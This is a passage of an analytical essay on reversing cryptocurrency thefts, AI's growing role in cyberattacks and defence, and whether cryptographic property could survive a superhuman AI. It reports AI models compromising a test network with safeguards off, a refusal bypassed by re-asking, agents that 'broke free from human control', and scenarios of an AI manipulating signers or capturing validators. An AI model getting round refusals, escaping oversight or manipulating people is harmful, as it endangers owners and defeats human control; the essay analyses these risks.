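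Miners with most of the computing power can freeze a thief's coins through a soft fork that rejects payments from his address, and nobody else has to upgrade. But they can't return the coins this way, because old nodes would reject a transfer without the thief's signature. Returning them requires a hard fork, so everyone who wants to stay on the same network has to upgrade.

Networks with few validators have faster options. The validators can agree to stop producing blocks, which halts all payments while developers prepare a fix. Some networks also have a built-in freeze function that works like a stablecoin issuer's list of blocked addresses, and on some of these the operators can add addresses without new software.

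### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016, more than 11,000 people put in about 12 million ether, which was worth some $150 million and made up about a seventh of all the ether in existence. Investors would vote on which projects to fund, and anyone who disagreed could leave by moving their share into a smaller copy of the fund.

The DAO's code for leaving paid out a withdrawal before subtracting it from the balance. The safe order is to subtract first, because paying a contract runs that contract's own code. On 17 June an attacker used a contract that requested another payment each time one arrived, before The DAO had subtracted the last. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

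He couldn't spend it yet, because the code locked ether in a new copy of the fund for at least 27 days. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of his reach.

Developers first proposed a soft fork to freeze the money, but dropped the plan after researchers noticed that anyone could send miners transactions that required a lot of computation and ended in a forbidden transfer. Miners would do the work and collect no fee, so an attacker could paralyse them for almost nothing.

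The remaining option was a hard fork. The new software moved the ether from The DAO and its copies to a contract that let depositors withdraw it. The fork changed only those balances and left everyone else's payments in place, although people often call it a rollback.

Ether holders voted on an unofficial website, with votes weighted by ether. About 87% of the weighted vote favoured the fork, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. Developers made the fork the default in Ethereum's main program, with an option to refuse it. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, and miners with about 85% of the mining power followed it.

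Supporters argued that the theft was obvious and that undoing it would hurt only the thief, since he had not yet sold the coins. They also worried about leaving more than 4% of all ether with a criminal, because Ethereum's developers planned to give votes to whoever staked the most.

Opponents pointed to The DAO's own terms, under which its code overrode any description of it. On that reading, the attacker had only used the contract as written, and someone claiming to be him argued this in a published letter. The argument is weak, because few depositors can have meant to agree to such a use. The better objection was about precedent. Ethereum appealed to people because nobody could interfere with its contracts. Now its leading developers, some of whom had been involved with The DAO, were interfering for a fund too large to ignore, when depositors in a small contract could not expect the same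 help.

Some miners and users kept the old record, which became Ethereum Classic. The exchange Poloniex began trading Ethereum Classic coins on 24 July. The thief still had 3.6 million of them, worth several million dollars. Owners could reject the majority's decision, but those who did were left with coins worth much less than ether.

### BNB Chain and Sui

Later rescues were much faster. On 6 October 2022 an attacker used forged proofs to make a bridge on BNB Chain, a network started by Binance, issue two million new BNB coins worth about $570 million. The coins came from nobody's account, but they diluted everyone else's holdings. BNB Chain had only 26 active validators. Its core team contacted them, and they halted the network about four hours after the first forged withdrawal. Nobody could make a payment for roughly eight hours, until the validators restarted the network with software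 that blocked the attacker's address. *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), a study by the security lab of the exchange Bybit, estimates that only $100 million to $110 million had reached other networks.

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange built from smart contracts on the Sui network, through a flaw in its mathematical code. Sui's software had included a freeze function since April 2023, but the public learned of it only after the theft. Validators froze $162 million the same day by adding the attacker's addresses to private lists on their own machines and restarting. A Sui transaction needs the approval of validators with two-thirds of the stake, so any group with more than a third can block one.

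The freeze required no vote beforehand. A week later, validators with 90.9% of the stake voted to take the coins back. An upgrade then moved them, without the attacker's signature, to a multisignature wallet that held them for the victims.

### KelpDAO and Arbitrum's Security Council

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ether. On 18 April 2026 thieves took $292 million in rsETH through its bridge and used some of it as collateral to borrow ether from Aave, a lending service. Part of that ether was on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and keeps its customers' ether in a bridge contract on Ethereum.

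Arbitrum has a 12-member Security Council, and any nine members can replace the network's core contracts at once. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the members upgraded a contract on Ethereum so that it could send instructions in someone else's name. They used it to transfer 30,765.67 ether from a thief's address, as though the thief had requested it, and then restored the original contract. Only a further governance action could release the ether from the address that received it.

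The notice dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April. But The Block published *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) at 12:26 a.m. that day, so the council must have acted on 20 April, about two days after the theft.

The plan was to use the ether to repay rsETH holders. Aave Labs and four other companies asked holders of ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, to approve this, and 90.96% of the votes in a preliminary poll were in favor, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). On 1 May, lawyers for families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a notice that barred the transfer. The judgments total more than $877 million before interest, according to the news site Unchained. The lawyers argued that the thieves worked for North Korea, so the ether was North Korean property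 and the families could claim it.

Aave replied that "a thief does not own what he steals" and that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement, according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). Ordinary property law supports the first point. On 8 May the court let the vote go ahead on condition that the ether went to a company, Aave LLC, which may not use it until the court agrees. The Defiant notes that the ruling was procedural, and the court did not decide who owns the ether.

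The governance team of L2BEAT, a group that assesses networks like Arbitrum, voted for the transfer. In the forum discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP*, it wrote that the court had not compelled the token holders to take this course. That somewhat overstates their freedom to choose, since the amended proposal, in Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), states that the court's order "forces a modification" of what holders had first approved.

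The council acted faster after the Binance theft. It froze 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, four hours after the first stolen withdrawal and two minutes before Binance's engineers finished securing their own wallet. In *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, Brooks (2026) values these coins at $30 million, about half a percent of Binance's loss.

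| Case | Taken | Frozen | Who decided | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | more than $50 million | nearly all | Developers, miners and users | 33 days |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | $570 million | about $460 million | Core team and 26 validators | about 4 hours |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | $162 million | Sui's validators | same day |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | At least 9 of 12 council members | about 2 days |
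| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | $30 million on Arbitrum | At least 9 of 12 council members | 4 hours |

The council also uses its emergency powers before anyone has stolen anything. Chae (2026) reports in *Arbitrum Blocks New Stylus Activations over Fears of AI Attacks* that on 2 October 2026 the council blocked new contracts that use Stylus, one of Arbitrum's programming systems, because it feared attacks by AI. Existing contracts kept running.

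### How many networks can freeze an account

Bybit's security lab searched the code of 166 networks for a way to block chosen addresses from using the network's own coin, and found one in 16. In five, including BNB Chain, the list of blocked addresses is part of the public code. In ten, including Sui, it is in settings files on the operators' machines, where outsiders can't see it. In the last, HECO, it is in a contract that an administrator can update instantly. Another 19 networks could add a freeze with modest changes. The lab also examined Bitcoin and Ethereum, and put them in neither group.

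These numbers are probably too low. The lab used an AI model to pick out likely networks, then checked those by hand. It had tuned the model's instructions on a single network, Sui. The hand checks caught false alarms, such as a feature that lets users block unwanted deposits, but they would not catch a network the model had missed. The lab admits that it first cleared one network, Plume, after reading only half its code.

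The definition also excludes other ways of taking coins. Arbitrum is among the 19 networks that could add a freeze, but five months after the study came out, its council took the KelpDAO ether without needing a list of blocked addresses. A network's developers can also write the function after a theft, as VeChain's did in 2019, blocking 469 addresses after thieves took $6.6 million of its coins.

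### Steem and Hive, 2020

Steem was a social network that paid writers in its own coin. Twenty elected "witnesses" produced most of its blocks. An account's voting weight was proportional to its coins, and it could give that full weight to each of up to 30 witnesses, so whoever controlled the most voting coins could choose all 20.

In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival network Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem. Steemit owned roughly a fifth of the coins, which it had mined at the start and promised to spend on development. Steem's witnesses, who produce its blocks, feared that Sun would vote with Steemit's coins. They used a soft fork to freeze the coins, although Sun had paid for the company and had not yet broken its promise.

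On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted with their customers' coins without asking them. Together with Sun's supporters, they replaced the top 20 witnesses with new ones, who lifted the freeze. Steem locked voting coins for up to 13 weeks, so the exchanges had also tied up deposits that customers might want back. Binance and Huobi said they had misunderstood the purpose of the vote and withdrew their support within days.

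The old witnesses and their supporters left on 20 March and started Hive, a copy of Steem where most people's balances matched their Steem balances. Steemit and a list of accounts that had voted for Sun's witnesses received nothing, although some of those accounts later received coins on appeal.

Two months later, Steem's new witnesses adopted a hard fork that took 23.6 million coins, worth about $5 million, from 64 accounts, many belonging to supporters of Hive. Someone with access to the seized coins sent them to the exchange Bittrex with a note asking it to return them to their owners.

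An owner of Steem could lose her coins on either network because of how she had voted, even though no key had failed and nobody had broken into anything. The custodians who decided the first round did so by voting with their customers' coins.

### When the participants refused

In May 2017 more than 50 companies, along with pools that had over 80% of Bitcoin's mining power, agreed on a plan later called SegWit2x. The first part was SegWit, a soft fork that changed how blocks store signatures and took effect in August. The second was a hard fork, planned for November, that would double the basic block size to two megabytes.

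Most of Bitcoin Core's developers refused to write or endorse the SegWit2x hard fork, and many users declined to run its software. The exchange Bitfinex let customers trade claims on the two future coins, and the SegWit2x coin never came close to the price of the existing one, so miners who switched would have earned a coin that buyers valued less. Bitfinex also said the existing version would keep the name bitcoin even if it had less mining power. The organisers called off the fork on 8 November, about a week before it was due, because they had too little support.

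The episode is good evidence that a mining majority can't impose a hard fork on Bitcoin. It is weaker evidence that a majority can't impose a soft fork that freezes someone's coins, because old nodes would accept the new blocks without their owners having to do anything.

Ethereum's users refused a rescue less than two years after The DAO. In November 2017 someone accidentally destroyed shared code, which permanently locked about 514,000 ether in nearly 600 wallets supplied by the company Parity. No thief had the coins, and restoring the code would have taken nothing from anyone. In a coin-weighted vote the following April, about 55% opposed restoring it, and developers let the proposal drop. So the fear that one rescue would make rescues routine has not come true on Ethereum.

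In May 2019, hackers took about 7,000 bitcoin from Binance, and its chief executive considered paying miners to replace the blocks that recorded the theft. He gave up the idea within hours, saying it could damage bitcoin's credibility and split the community.

Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, urged Ethereum to reverse the Bybit theft of February 2025. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, suggested that the community might vote on it. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers, explained why a fork like the one used after the DAO theft would not work. The DAO thief had to wait weeks before he could spend anything, so a fork could change a few balances without affecting anyone else, but Bybit's thieves scattered the ether within hours and began swapping it for other coins.

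Replacing all the blocks since the theft would have undone more than a million unrelated payments for each day that passed. It would also have let some people keep both sides of a trade. If Alice had sold ether for dollars that afternoon, she would have got the ether back and kept the dollars. The refusal was therefore partly about principle and partly about speed, so it does not show what Ethereum's users would do if a thief left $1.4 billion in one locked contract for a month.

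Bitcoin has no council that can move stolen coins. According to Thompson (2026), *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*, Binance obtained court orders in Abu Dhabi over the bitcoin it lost in October 2026 and sent notice of them to the thieves' addresses through bitcoin transactions.

### Bitcoin's own correction

Bitcoin's users once replaced a day's blocks, after someone created 184 billion bitcoins in a single transaction on 15 August 2010, though the network's rules allow only 21 million. The transaction passed the software's check because the sum of two amounts was too large to store and wrapped round to a small negative number.

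Nakamoto released a repaired version within hours. Miners who installed it built a competing chain without the false coins. By the next day, that chain had overtaken the old one and replaced 53 of its blocks. The miners of those blocks lost 2,650 bitcoins in rewards, worth about $190 at the time.

Bitcoin's repair made the software enforce the 21 million limit, a rule that everyone already accepted. In the DAO fork, people had to judge who deserved the money, because the thief went against the intentions behind one contract but broke no rule of Ethereum's. The false coins created on BNB Chain in 2022 resemble Bitcoin's, but the remedy there included a list of blocked addresses that is still in the code.

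### The power to undo a theft

To undo a theft, somebody has to decide who deserves the coins, and whoever can act on that decision can also take coins from an honest owner. In replies to the council's notice, several Arbitrum users praised the freeze but asked who may request one and what evidence the council needs. One pointed out that the power to act in another person's name was not limited to recovering stolen funds.

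Nobody has shown that the council misused that power. But 11 days after it took the KelpDAO ether from the thief, the families' lawyers had a notice barring its return. No court could get at the coins while the thief had them, but a New York judge could decide where they went once identifiable people could move them. A government that wanted a dissident's coins could serve the same people with the same kind of order, and a thief who obtained nine of their keys could take everyone's coins.

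One safeguard is to allow a quick freeze but require a slower process to decide what happens to the frozen coins. On 5 November Binance asked ARB holders to return the coins frozen on Arbitrum. It expected the process to take about 49 days, according to PinNews's *Binance Asks Arbitrum DAO to Return 8,426 Frozen ETH and ARB* (2026). Three Binance companies offered to cover the council members' legal costs without limit. By early December the vote had 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

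The delay stops a few insiders from quickly spending what they have frozen, but it is hard on an owner whose funds were frozen by mistake. PinNews reports that a proposal needs the backing of a million ARB before it can go to a vote. Binance could meet that threshold, but someone with $10,000 in a frozen account probably couldn't.

Doing without such a power has a price too. Sui's validators recovered $162 million for Cetus's customers, while Bybit's ether went to North Korea.

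### Do size and age predict restraint?

The cases only partly support the idea that a large, old network is harder to change because more people have to agree and more of them have something to lose.

| Case | Network's age | Approximate value of all its coins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's false coins, 2010 | 19 months | $260,000 | Corrected |
| The DAO (Ethereum), 2016 | 1 year | $1 billion | Reversed |
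| Parity wallets (Ethereum), 2018 | almost 3 years | $55 billion | Refused |
| Binance theft (Bitcoin), 2019 | 10 years | $100 billion | Refused |
| Seizure on Steem, 2020 | 4 years | under $100 million | Coins taken |
| Ethereum Classic attacks, 2020 | 4 years since the split | $0.8 billion | Losses left in place |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | 2 years | $45 billion | Halted and froze |
| Bybit theft (Ethereum), 2025 | 9 years | $330 billion | Refused |
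| Cetus (Sui), 2025 | 2 years | $13 billion | Froze and returned |

A network's size poorly predicts whether its participants will intervene. BNB Chain, which intervened in 2022, was then worth almost as much as Ethereum was when it refused to help the Parity owners, and tiny Ethereum Classic did not reverse the exchanges' losses. Age is a better predictor, since the oldest networks in the table refused every time. But those are only Bitcoin and Ethereum, so something else they share could explain the refusals. Arbitrum was five years old when its council made the October freeze.

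The number of people who have to agree explains more of the cases. Nine signers, 20 witnesses or 26 validators can reach a decision in a chat group in an afternoon, and a court can find most of them. The DAO fork needed the consent of thousands of strangers and took a month. It worked only because the thief also had to wait.

Declining to reverse thefts has also cost most Bitcoin holders little so far, because the losses fell on other people. They have more at stake in the proposal to freeze coins with weak signatures, because a thief who sold Nakamoto's coins could lower the price of everyone else's.

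## What AI attackers and defenders can already do

The rescues after the DAO, Cetus and KelpDAO thefts all depended on people acting before the thief could spend the money. A faster attacker, or one who attacks many targets at once, would leave rescuers less time. By December 2026 AI systems could break into a well-defended test network without human help, but nobody has shown publicly that AI planned or carried out a large cryptocurrency theft.

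### AI in real thefts

According to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), the only AI known to have played a part in the Binance theft was the exchange's own internal tool, which the attackers used to gain access. This is evidence that a company's AI tools can give intruders a way in, but not that these intruders had AI of their own.

That second claim rests on opinion. Constantin reports that security experts think North Korean hackers may use AI models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees. The experts infer this from how complex and precise recent attacks have become. The inference is plausible, but patient people can do all of this without AI, and the same group had already tailored its attack on Bybit to a single wallet in early 2025.

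Michael Coates, head of security at the Solana Foundation, told a conference in November 2026 that North Korean operatives had stolen $400 million using deepfake video calls, in which AI generates a false face or voice. Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026), an AI-written summary of the event, gives no time period or list of cases for the figure. The video interview in the Binance case is not evidence of a deepfake, because a recruiter can lie about his job without faking his face. The speed of the laundering is also weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can split and forward coins in the thousands of "seemingly automated transactions" that Greig describes.

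The evidence is better outside cryptocurrency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors reported incidents involving software that lets an AI model run an intrusion, which security testers originally built for authorised use. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and states use it. The NCSC says the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses.

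In early November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both observations could be right if AI at first replaced human effort in attacks that would have happened anyway.

### The network around the keys

Custodians keep their signing systems on company networks, where some program must be able to request signatures so that customers can withdraw. An AI that can move through such a network could therefore steal funds without copying a key, as the Binance thieves did.

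The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this ability on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. It built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, this one had no deliberate weak route for the models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

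| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its test networks before. No model had completed one of its easier networks until April.

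Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than the institute had intended, though no login credentials.

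The setup error matters least for a comparison with Binance, because it gave the models roughly the access an attacker has after getting into one employee's machine, and Binance's attackers got that access with a fake job assignment. The lack of defenders matters more, because Binance's security team caught the first intrusion, and a competent team might well notice an AI agent during 15 hours of experiments. The test cannot show how often that would happen.

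Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, and are weak evidence of the rate on others. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On challenges that use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time at the easy level, 30% at medium and 39% at hard. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14%, 15% and 17% of the time at the same levels. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite".

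In July 2026, AI agents also broke into a real company's systems during an evaluation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for vetted security workers, so a thief could not simply repeat the institute's test with the public model. But he could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such models matched the best closed models of four months earlier. When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, asking again got past the refusal. A test run of 100 million tokens of text cost $1.19 with DeepSeek, against about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These are prices per run, and a weaker model may need many more runs to succeed.

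If the four-month lag holds, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in about March 2027. The AI Security Institute cautions that its comparison covers progress only up to February 2026 and cannot be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the later jumps.

### When an attack pays

A thief who wants money should attack when *pV* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the amount he would keep, and *C* is the cost of trying, including wages, computing, laundering and the risk of prison. The smallest prize worth pursuing is therefore *C*/*p*.

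This example uses invented numbers. A thief buys a leaked list of 10,000 people who hold their own keys. Of these, 100 have $50,000 each, 1,900 have $5,000 each and 8,000 have $500 each. He poses as technical support, tailors his approach to each person, and succeeds 2% of the time.

| Cost per attempt | Smallest holding worth attacking | People worth attacking | Expected victims | Expected profit |
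|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (a skilled person's time) | $25,000 | 100 | 2 | $50,000 |
| $20 (AI with some human help) | $1,000 | 2,000 | 40 | $250,000 |
| $2 (AI alone) | $100 | 10,000 | 200 | $350,000 |

When the cost of an attack falls from $500 to $2, the number of victims rises a hundredfold but profit rises only sevenfold, because the added victims have little to steal. Cheap AI would remove the protection that small holders get from being poor targets. They already receive mass-mailed scams, but attackers could use AI to target each of them individually, as they used to do only with rich victims.

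The cost of an attack hardly matters when the target is one of the largest custodians. About $3.5 billion of what the Binance thieves took escaped the freezes. At $60 million per attack, that would pay for the successful attack and the 57 others that Binance says it blocked. This calculation relies on hindsight, and some of the 57 may have been weak attempts, but attacks on Binance were worth making long before AI made them cheaper. AI would add to the danger mainly by raising the chance of success or by letting less skilled groups try.

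### More thefts, mostly smaller

Thefts in 2026 partly fit the pattern that falling costs would produce. DefiLlama counted 377 incidents in the first 11 months, up from 134 in the same months of 2025, while the median loss fell from $811,000 to about $400,000. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) summarises these numbers from Immunefi's latest monthly report. Total losses were $8.84 billion, mostly from Binance.

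Flaws in contract code caused about half of the incidents but only 5% of the losses, or roughly $2.3 million per contract theft. Incidents rose from 14 in November 2025 to 50 in November 2026, although losses fell 40% to $107.1 million. The Balancer theft accounts for most of the fall because it made up the bulk of the November 2025 total.

AI is not the only possible explanation. Coin prices fell during 2026, which reduces the dollar value of a typical theft. Counting small incidents more thoroughly would also raise the total number of incidents and lower the median loss. Nobody has published how many of the 377 incidents involved AI.

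### What defenders have gained

People looking for flaws on the owners' behalf are also finding more of them. Immunefi, which runs programmes that reward such reports, confirmed 37 critical flaws in November 2026, up from six a year earlier. All 37 were in software already in use, and 19 put users' money directly at risk. From January to November, projects paid $13.7 million for reports of critical flaws, up from $6.1 million, and the number of researchers paid for them rose from 107 to 207. Gonçalo Magalhães, Immunefi's head of security, attributes much of the increase to AI and says researchers often find complex flaws in several projects on the same day. His judgement is informed, but Immunefi makes its money from the reward programmes.

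Over 11 months, thefts rose 2.8-fold and payments for reports rose 2.2-fold, which slightly favours the attackers. The November figures favour the defenders, with critical reports up about sixfold and thefts about 3.6-fold, but they deserve less weight because the rise in reports started from only six. The 207 researchers earned an average of about $66,000 each, a small fraction of the average contract theft, though they could keep the money without laundering it or fearing arrest.

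AI can also find faults in the networks around the keys. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute used several models to search a test version of its research platform for faults. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

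Watching for intruders still works too. The NCSC says current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that this may change if their makers start to care about stealth. But a custodian that removes an intruder and leaves the intruder's changes in place may spare the next one most of the work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by taking over an intrusion a different model had begun.

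### Who gains more from the same tools

Defenders may have the advantage because they can run the same models on their own systems first and permanently fix each flaw they find. If these models find nearly every flaw, later attackers should have little left to find.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, disagrees, at least for the near future. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives his reasons. An attacking AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, so it can keep trying unsupervised. Defenders often can't tell whether a change has prevented anything. They also work on live systems, where a mistaken repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. At an exchange, an AI that wrongly shut down withdrawals would keep honest customers from their money.

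Missing a flaw is worse when the property is cryptographic, because the thefts are often final. If a custodian's systems contain 20 serious flaws and its staff have a 95% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it, there is still a 64% chance that the attacker finds at least one first. A bank robbed this way can often reverse the transfers, whereas outsiders froze less than half of what Binance lost.

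Withdrawal caps, delays and a separate check on each transaction can still limit how much a custodian loses to one flaw. Anchorage Digital, a company that holds coins for institutions, has new staff start work in person, gives them locked-down laptops and keeps development software off those machines. Its co-founder, Diogo Mónica, estimates that these steps cut internal exposure by 90% to 95%. None of these measures requires AI, and the NCSC says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

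The defenders' case is weakest for old contracts, because often nobody can repair a flaw in them, even if a defender finds it first. This was true of most of the robbed contracts in CyberChainBench. A public warning would reach thieves as well as depositors. Friendly hackers can sometimes use the flaw to move the money to safety, as they did at The DAO and Balancer, but depositors then have to trust strangers to return it.

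The Solana Foundation uses AI to examine contracts already running on its network, and Coates says this prevented more than $5 million in losses in a month. Outsiders can't easily check that figure because the losses never happened. Even if it is right, a depositor in a contract that can't be changed benefits only if someone friendly finds the flaw first and the depositor withdraws before a thief finds it too.

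## Could such property protect people from superhuman AI?

Thieves who use today's AI tools want money they can spend, and police can arrest them. A superhuman AI might have other goals, and courts might be unable to restrain it. Several writers on technology think cryptography could protect people's property even then, because neither money nor force can change the answer to a mathematical problem.

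### The case for yes

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former Coinbase executive, makes the boldest version of the argument in *All Property Becomes Cryptography*, where he predicts that blockchains will secure more than 99% of everything valuable, including buildings, cars, robots and drones. A digital signature would open the door or start the engine. He thinks there is no alternative, because hackers repeatedly get into the Pentagon's systems but not into large public blockchains.

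In *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, Lincoln Cannon (2024) makes a political argument against a singleton, meaning a single centralised power. He calls the US government in its current form "the world's juiciest target for superintelligence", because whoever captures it gains everything it controls. He wants to keep the rule of law but spread authority among many more holders, and he regards blockchains as the largest experiment so far in doing that.

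In *Gaming the Future*, Allison Duettmann (2024) updates a book she wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. They expect some future AIs to have values alien to ours. Voluntary exchange can still work without agreement on what is good, because each side accepts only deals it expects to benefit from. Cryptocurrency also tests software security, because thieves attack it constantly and insecure programs fail quickly. The programs that withstand these attacks could become the foundation for safer computing elsewhere.

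In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving a central authority more power. Cryptography is an extreme example, because a laptop can instantly create a key that no known computer could break. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, also points out that hackers who got into cryptocurrency wallets could anonymously take hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of it has not been taken in over a decade. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

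Buterin does not claim that these tools are enough. He says the best objection to his view came from AI safety researchers, who warned that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. Defenders would then have little time to rebuild anything. He also wants developers to build AI as a tool that extends a person's own mind, rather than as an independent agent.

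### Five premises

Together, these arguments imply that people's property would survive a superhuman AI if five things were true:

1. The AI cannot forge a signature.
2. Owners keep control of their keys, and nobody tricks them into signing.
3. The code does what its users think it does.
4. The AI does not control most miners or validators, or the people who change the rules.
5. An entry on the ledger commands real resources.

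The AI needs only one of these five safeguards to fail. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, there would be a 59% chance that all five held. An AI able to defeat one would probably defeat others too, so the failures would overlap and the chance of all five holding would be between 59% and 90%.

Signatures are the strongest part of the case. An intelligent attacker can find a shortcut if there is one, but otherwise still has to do all the work. Even with a million times as many computers as the billion imagined earlier, an AI using the best published method would need 11 million years to break bitcoin's curve. But a shortcut may exist, and in 2026 AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. If an AI were the only one to know a shortcut, it could forge signatures that everyone else still trusted.

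An AI could also persuade the owner to sign instead of breaking the cryptography. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen (2026) expects that an advanced AI could get people to sign away everything they own in a legally binding way. Delays and extra signers, which help against a fraudster in a hurry, would help less against a system that could spend months winning the trust of every signer.

An owner could have her own AI check each transaction, but she would then depend on its loyalty. Ethereum's ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a ledger, represents each agent as a token that its owner can transfer. This establishes who owns the agent, but it is much harder to ensure that the agent will still serve its owner when a smarter AI tries to turn it against her.

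A machine-checked proof that code meets its specification would constrain an AI as firmly as it constrains a human thief, and AI could make such proofs much easier to write. The specification can still leave out a rule that matters, as Balancer's did. Balancer also weakens Duettmann's argument about the test arena, because its flaw survived there for four years. A program that human thieves have failed to break may still have flaws that a better attacker would find. Plain bitcoin payments are the least exposed, because they use very little code.

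Cannon's argument depends on how many separate parties an AI would have to control. That could mean three mining pools on Bitcoin or nine council members on Arbitrum. An AI could hack, pay or persuade them, or it could openly buy enough mining machines to outpace all other miners. It could also gain influence over the rules without attacking anyone, if developers relied on it to write the software and users asked it which version to run.

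### From a token to a front door

Suppose all of that holds, and Alice controls a token that represents her house. Land registries generally do not recognise such tokens as title, so a company usually owns the house and the token represents a share in the company. To benefit from that share, Alice needs the company to recognise her as a shareholder, the registry to recognise the company as the owner, and a court to enforce both. If a stranger moves in and refuses to leave, she also needs the police, because controlling the token doesn't give her physical control of the house.

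The ledger also can't detect what happens at the house, so a smart contract that collects rent or pays for fire damage needs a person or a sensor to report it. A door sensor can count people going in but can't tell a squatter from a guest, and a water sensor can't tell a burst pipe from a deliberate flood. An attacker who controls the report can make the contract pay the wrong person without obtaining a private key, much as thieves have done by distorting price feeds.

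A ledger can show exactly who owns each token in a rental home while the tenants are still waiting for repairs. This problem has already reached the courts. In July 2025, Detroit sued RealT, a company that sells such tokens, over poor conditions at more than 400 properties.

Srinivasan would shorten the chain by connecting the lock to the ledger. He cites Hideyoshi Moriya, whose front door opens for whoever controls a particular name on Ethereum. The lock relies on a computer to look up who controls that name, but an attacker could impersonate that computer, replace the lock's software or break a window. Connecting the lock also makes a stolen cryptographic key more dangerous, because a thief on another continent could unlock the house for an accomplice. A reader replied to Srinivasan that enforcement is not the same as legitimacy, since people still have to accept that the person with the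 key ought to have the house.

Cryptographic enforcement suits machines better than houses. A car or robot can be built not to move until its controller receives a valid signature, much as an immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right key. A thief who tows the car away has to replace the controller before he can drive it. That work deters ordinary thieves, but an AI with its own workshops and robots might find it trivial.

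Cryptographically enforced property depends least on outside institutions when its owner spends it on something a computer can deliver. A data centre can accept a signed bitcoin payment and return an hour of computing without involving a court. But somebody has to guard the building and supply its electricity, and whoever can take the building by force can ignore the payment.

### One household and three adversaries

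Suppose Alice's household owns one bitcoin worth $46,500, $20,000 in a stablecoin, tokens for a $400,000 house, and $100,000 in tokenised company shares. Only the bitcoin, 8% of the total, is a native asset. The rest depends on promises and laws outside the ledger. How much the household loses depends on the kind of adversary it faces.

| Holding | Human thieves with AI | Many AIs that use the ledger | One dominant AI |
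|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Gone after one valid signature | Useful while AIs accept it | May buy nothing |
| Stablecoin | Issuer may freeze it in time | Depends on issuer and courts | Nobody can make the issuer pay |
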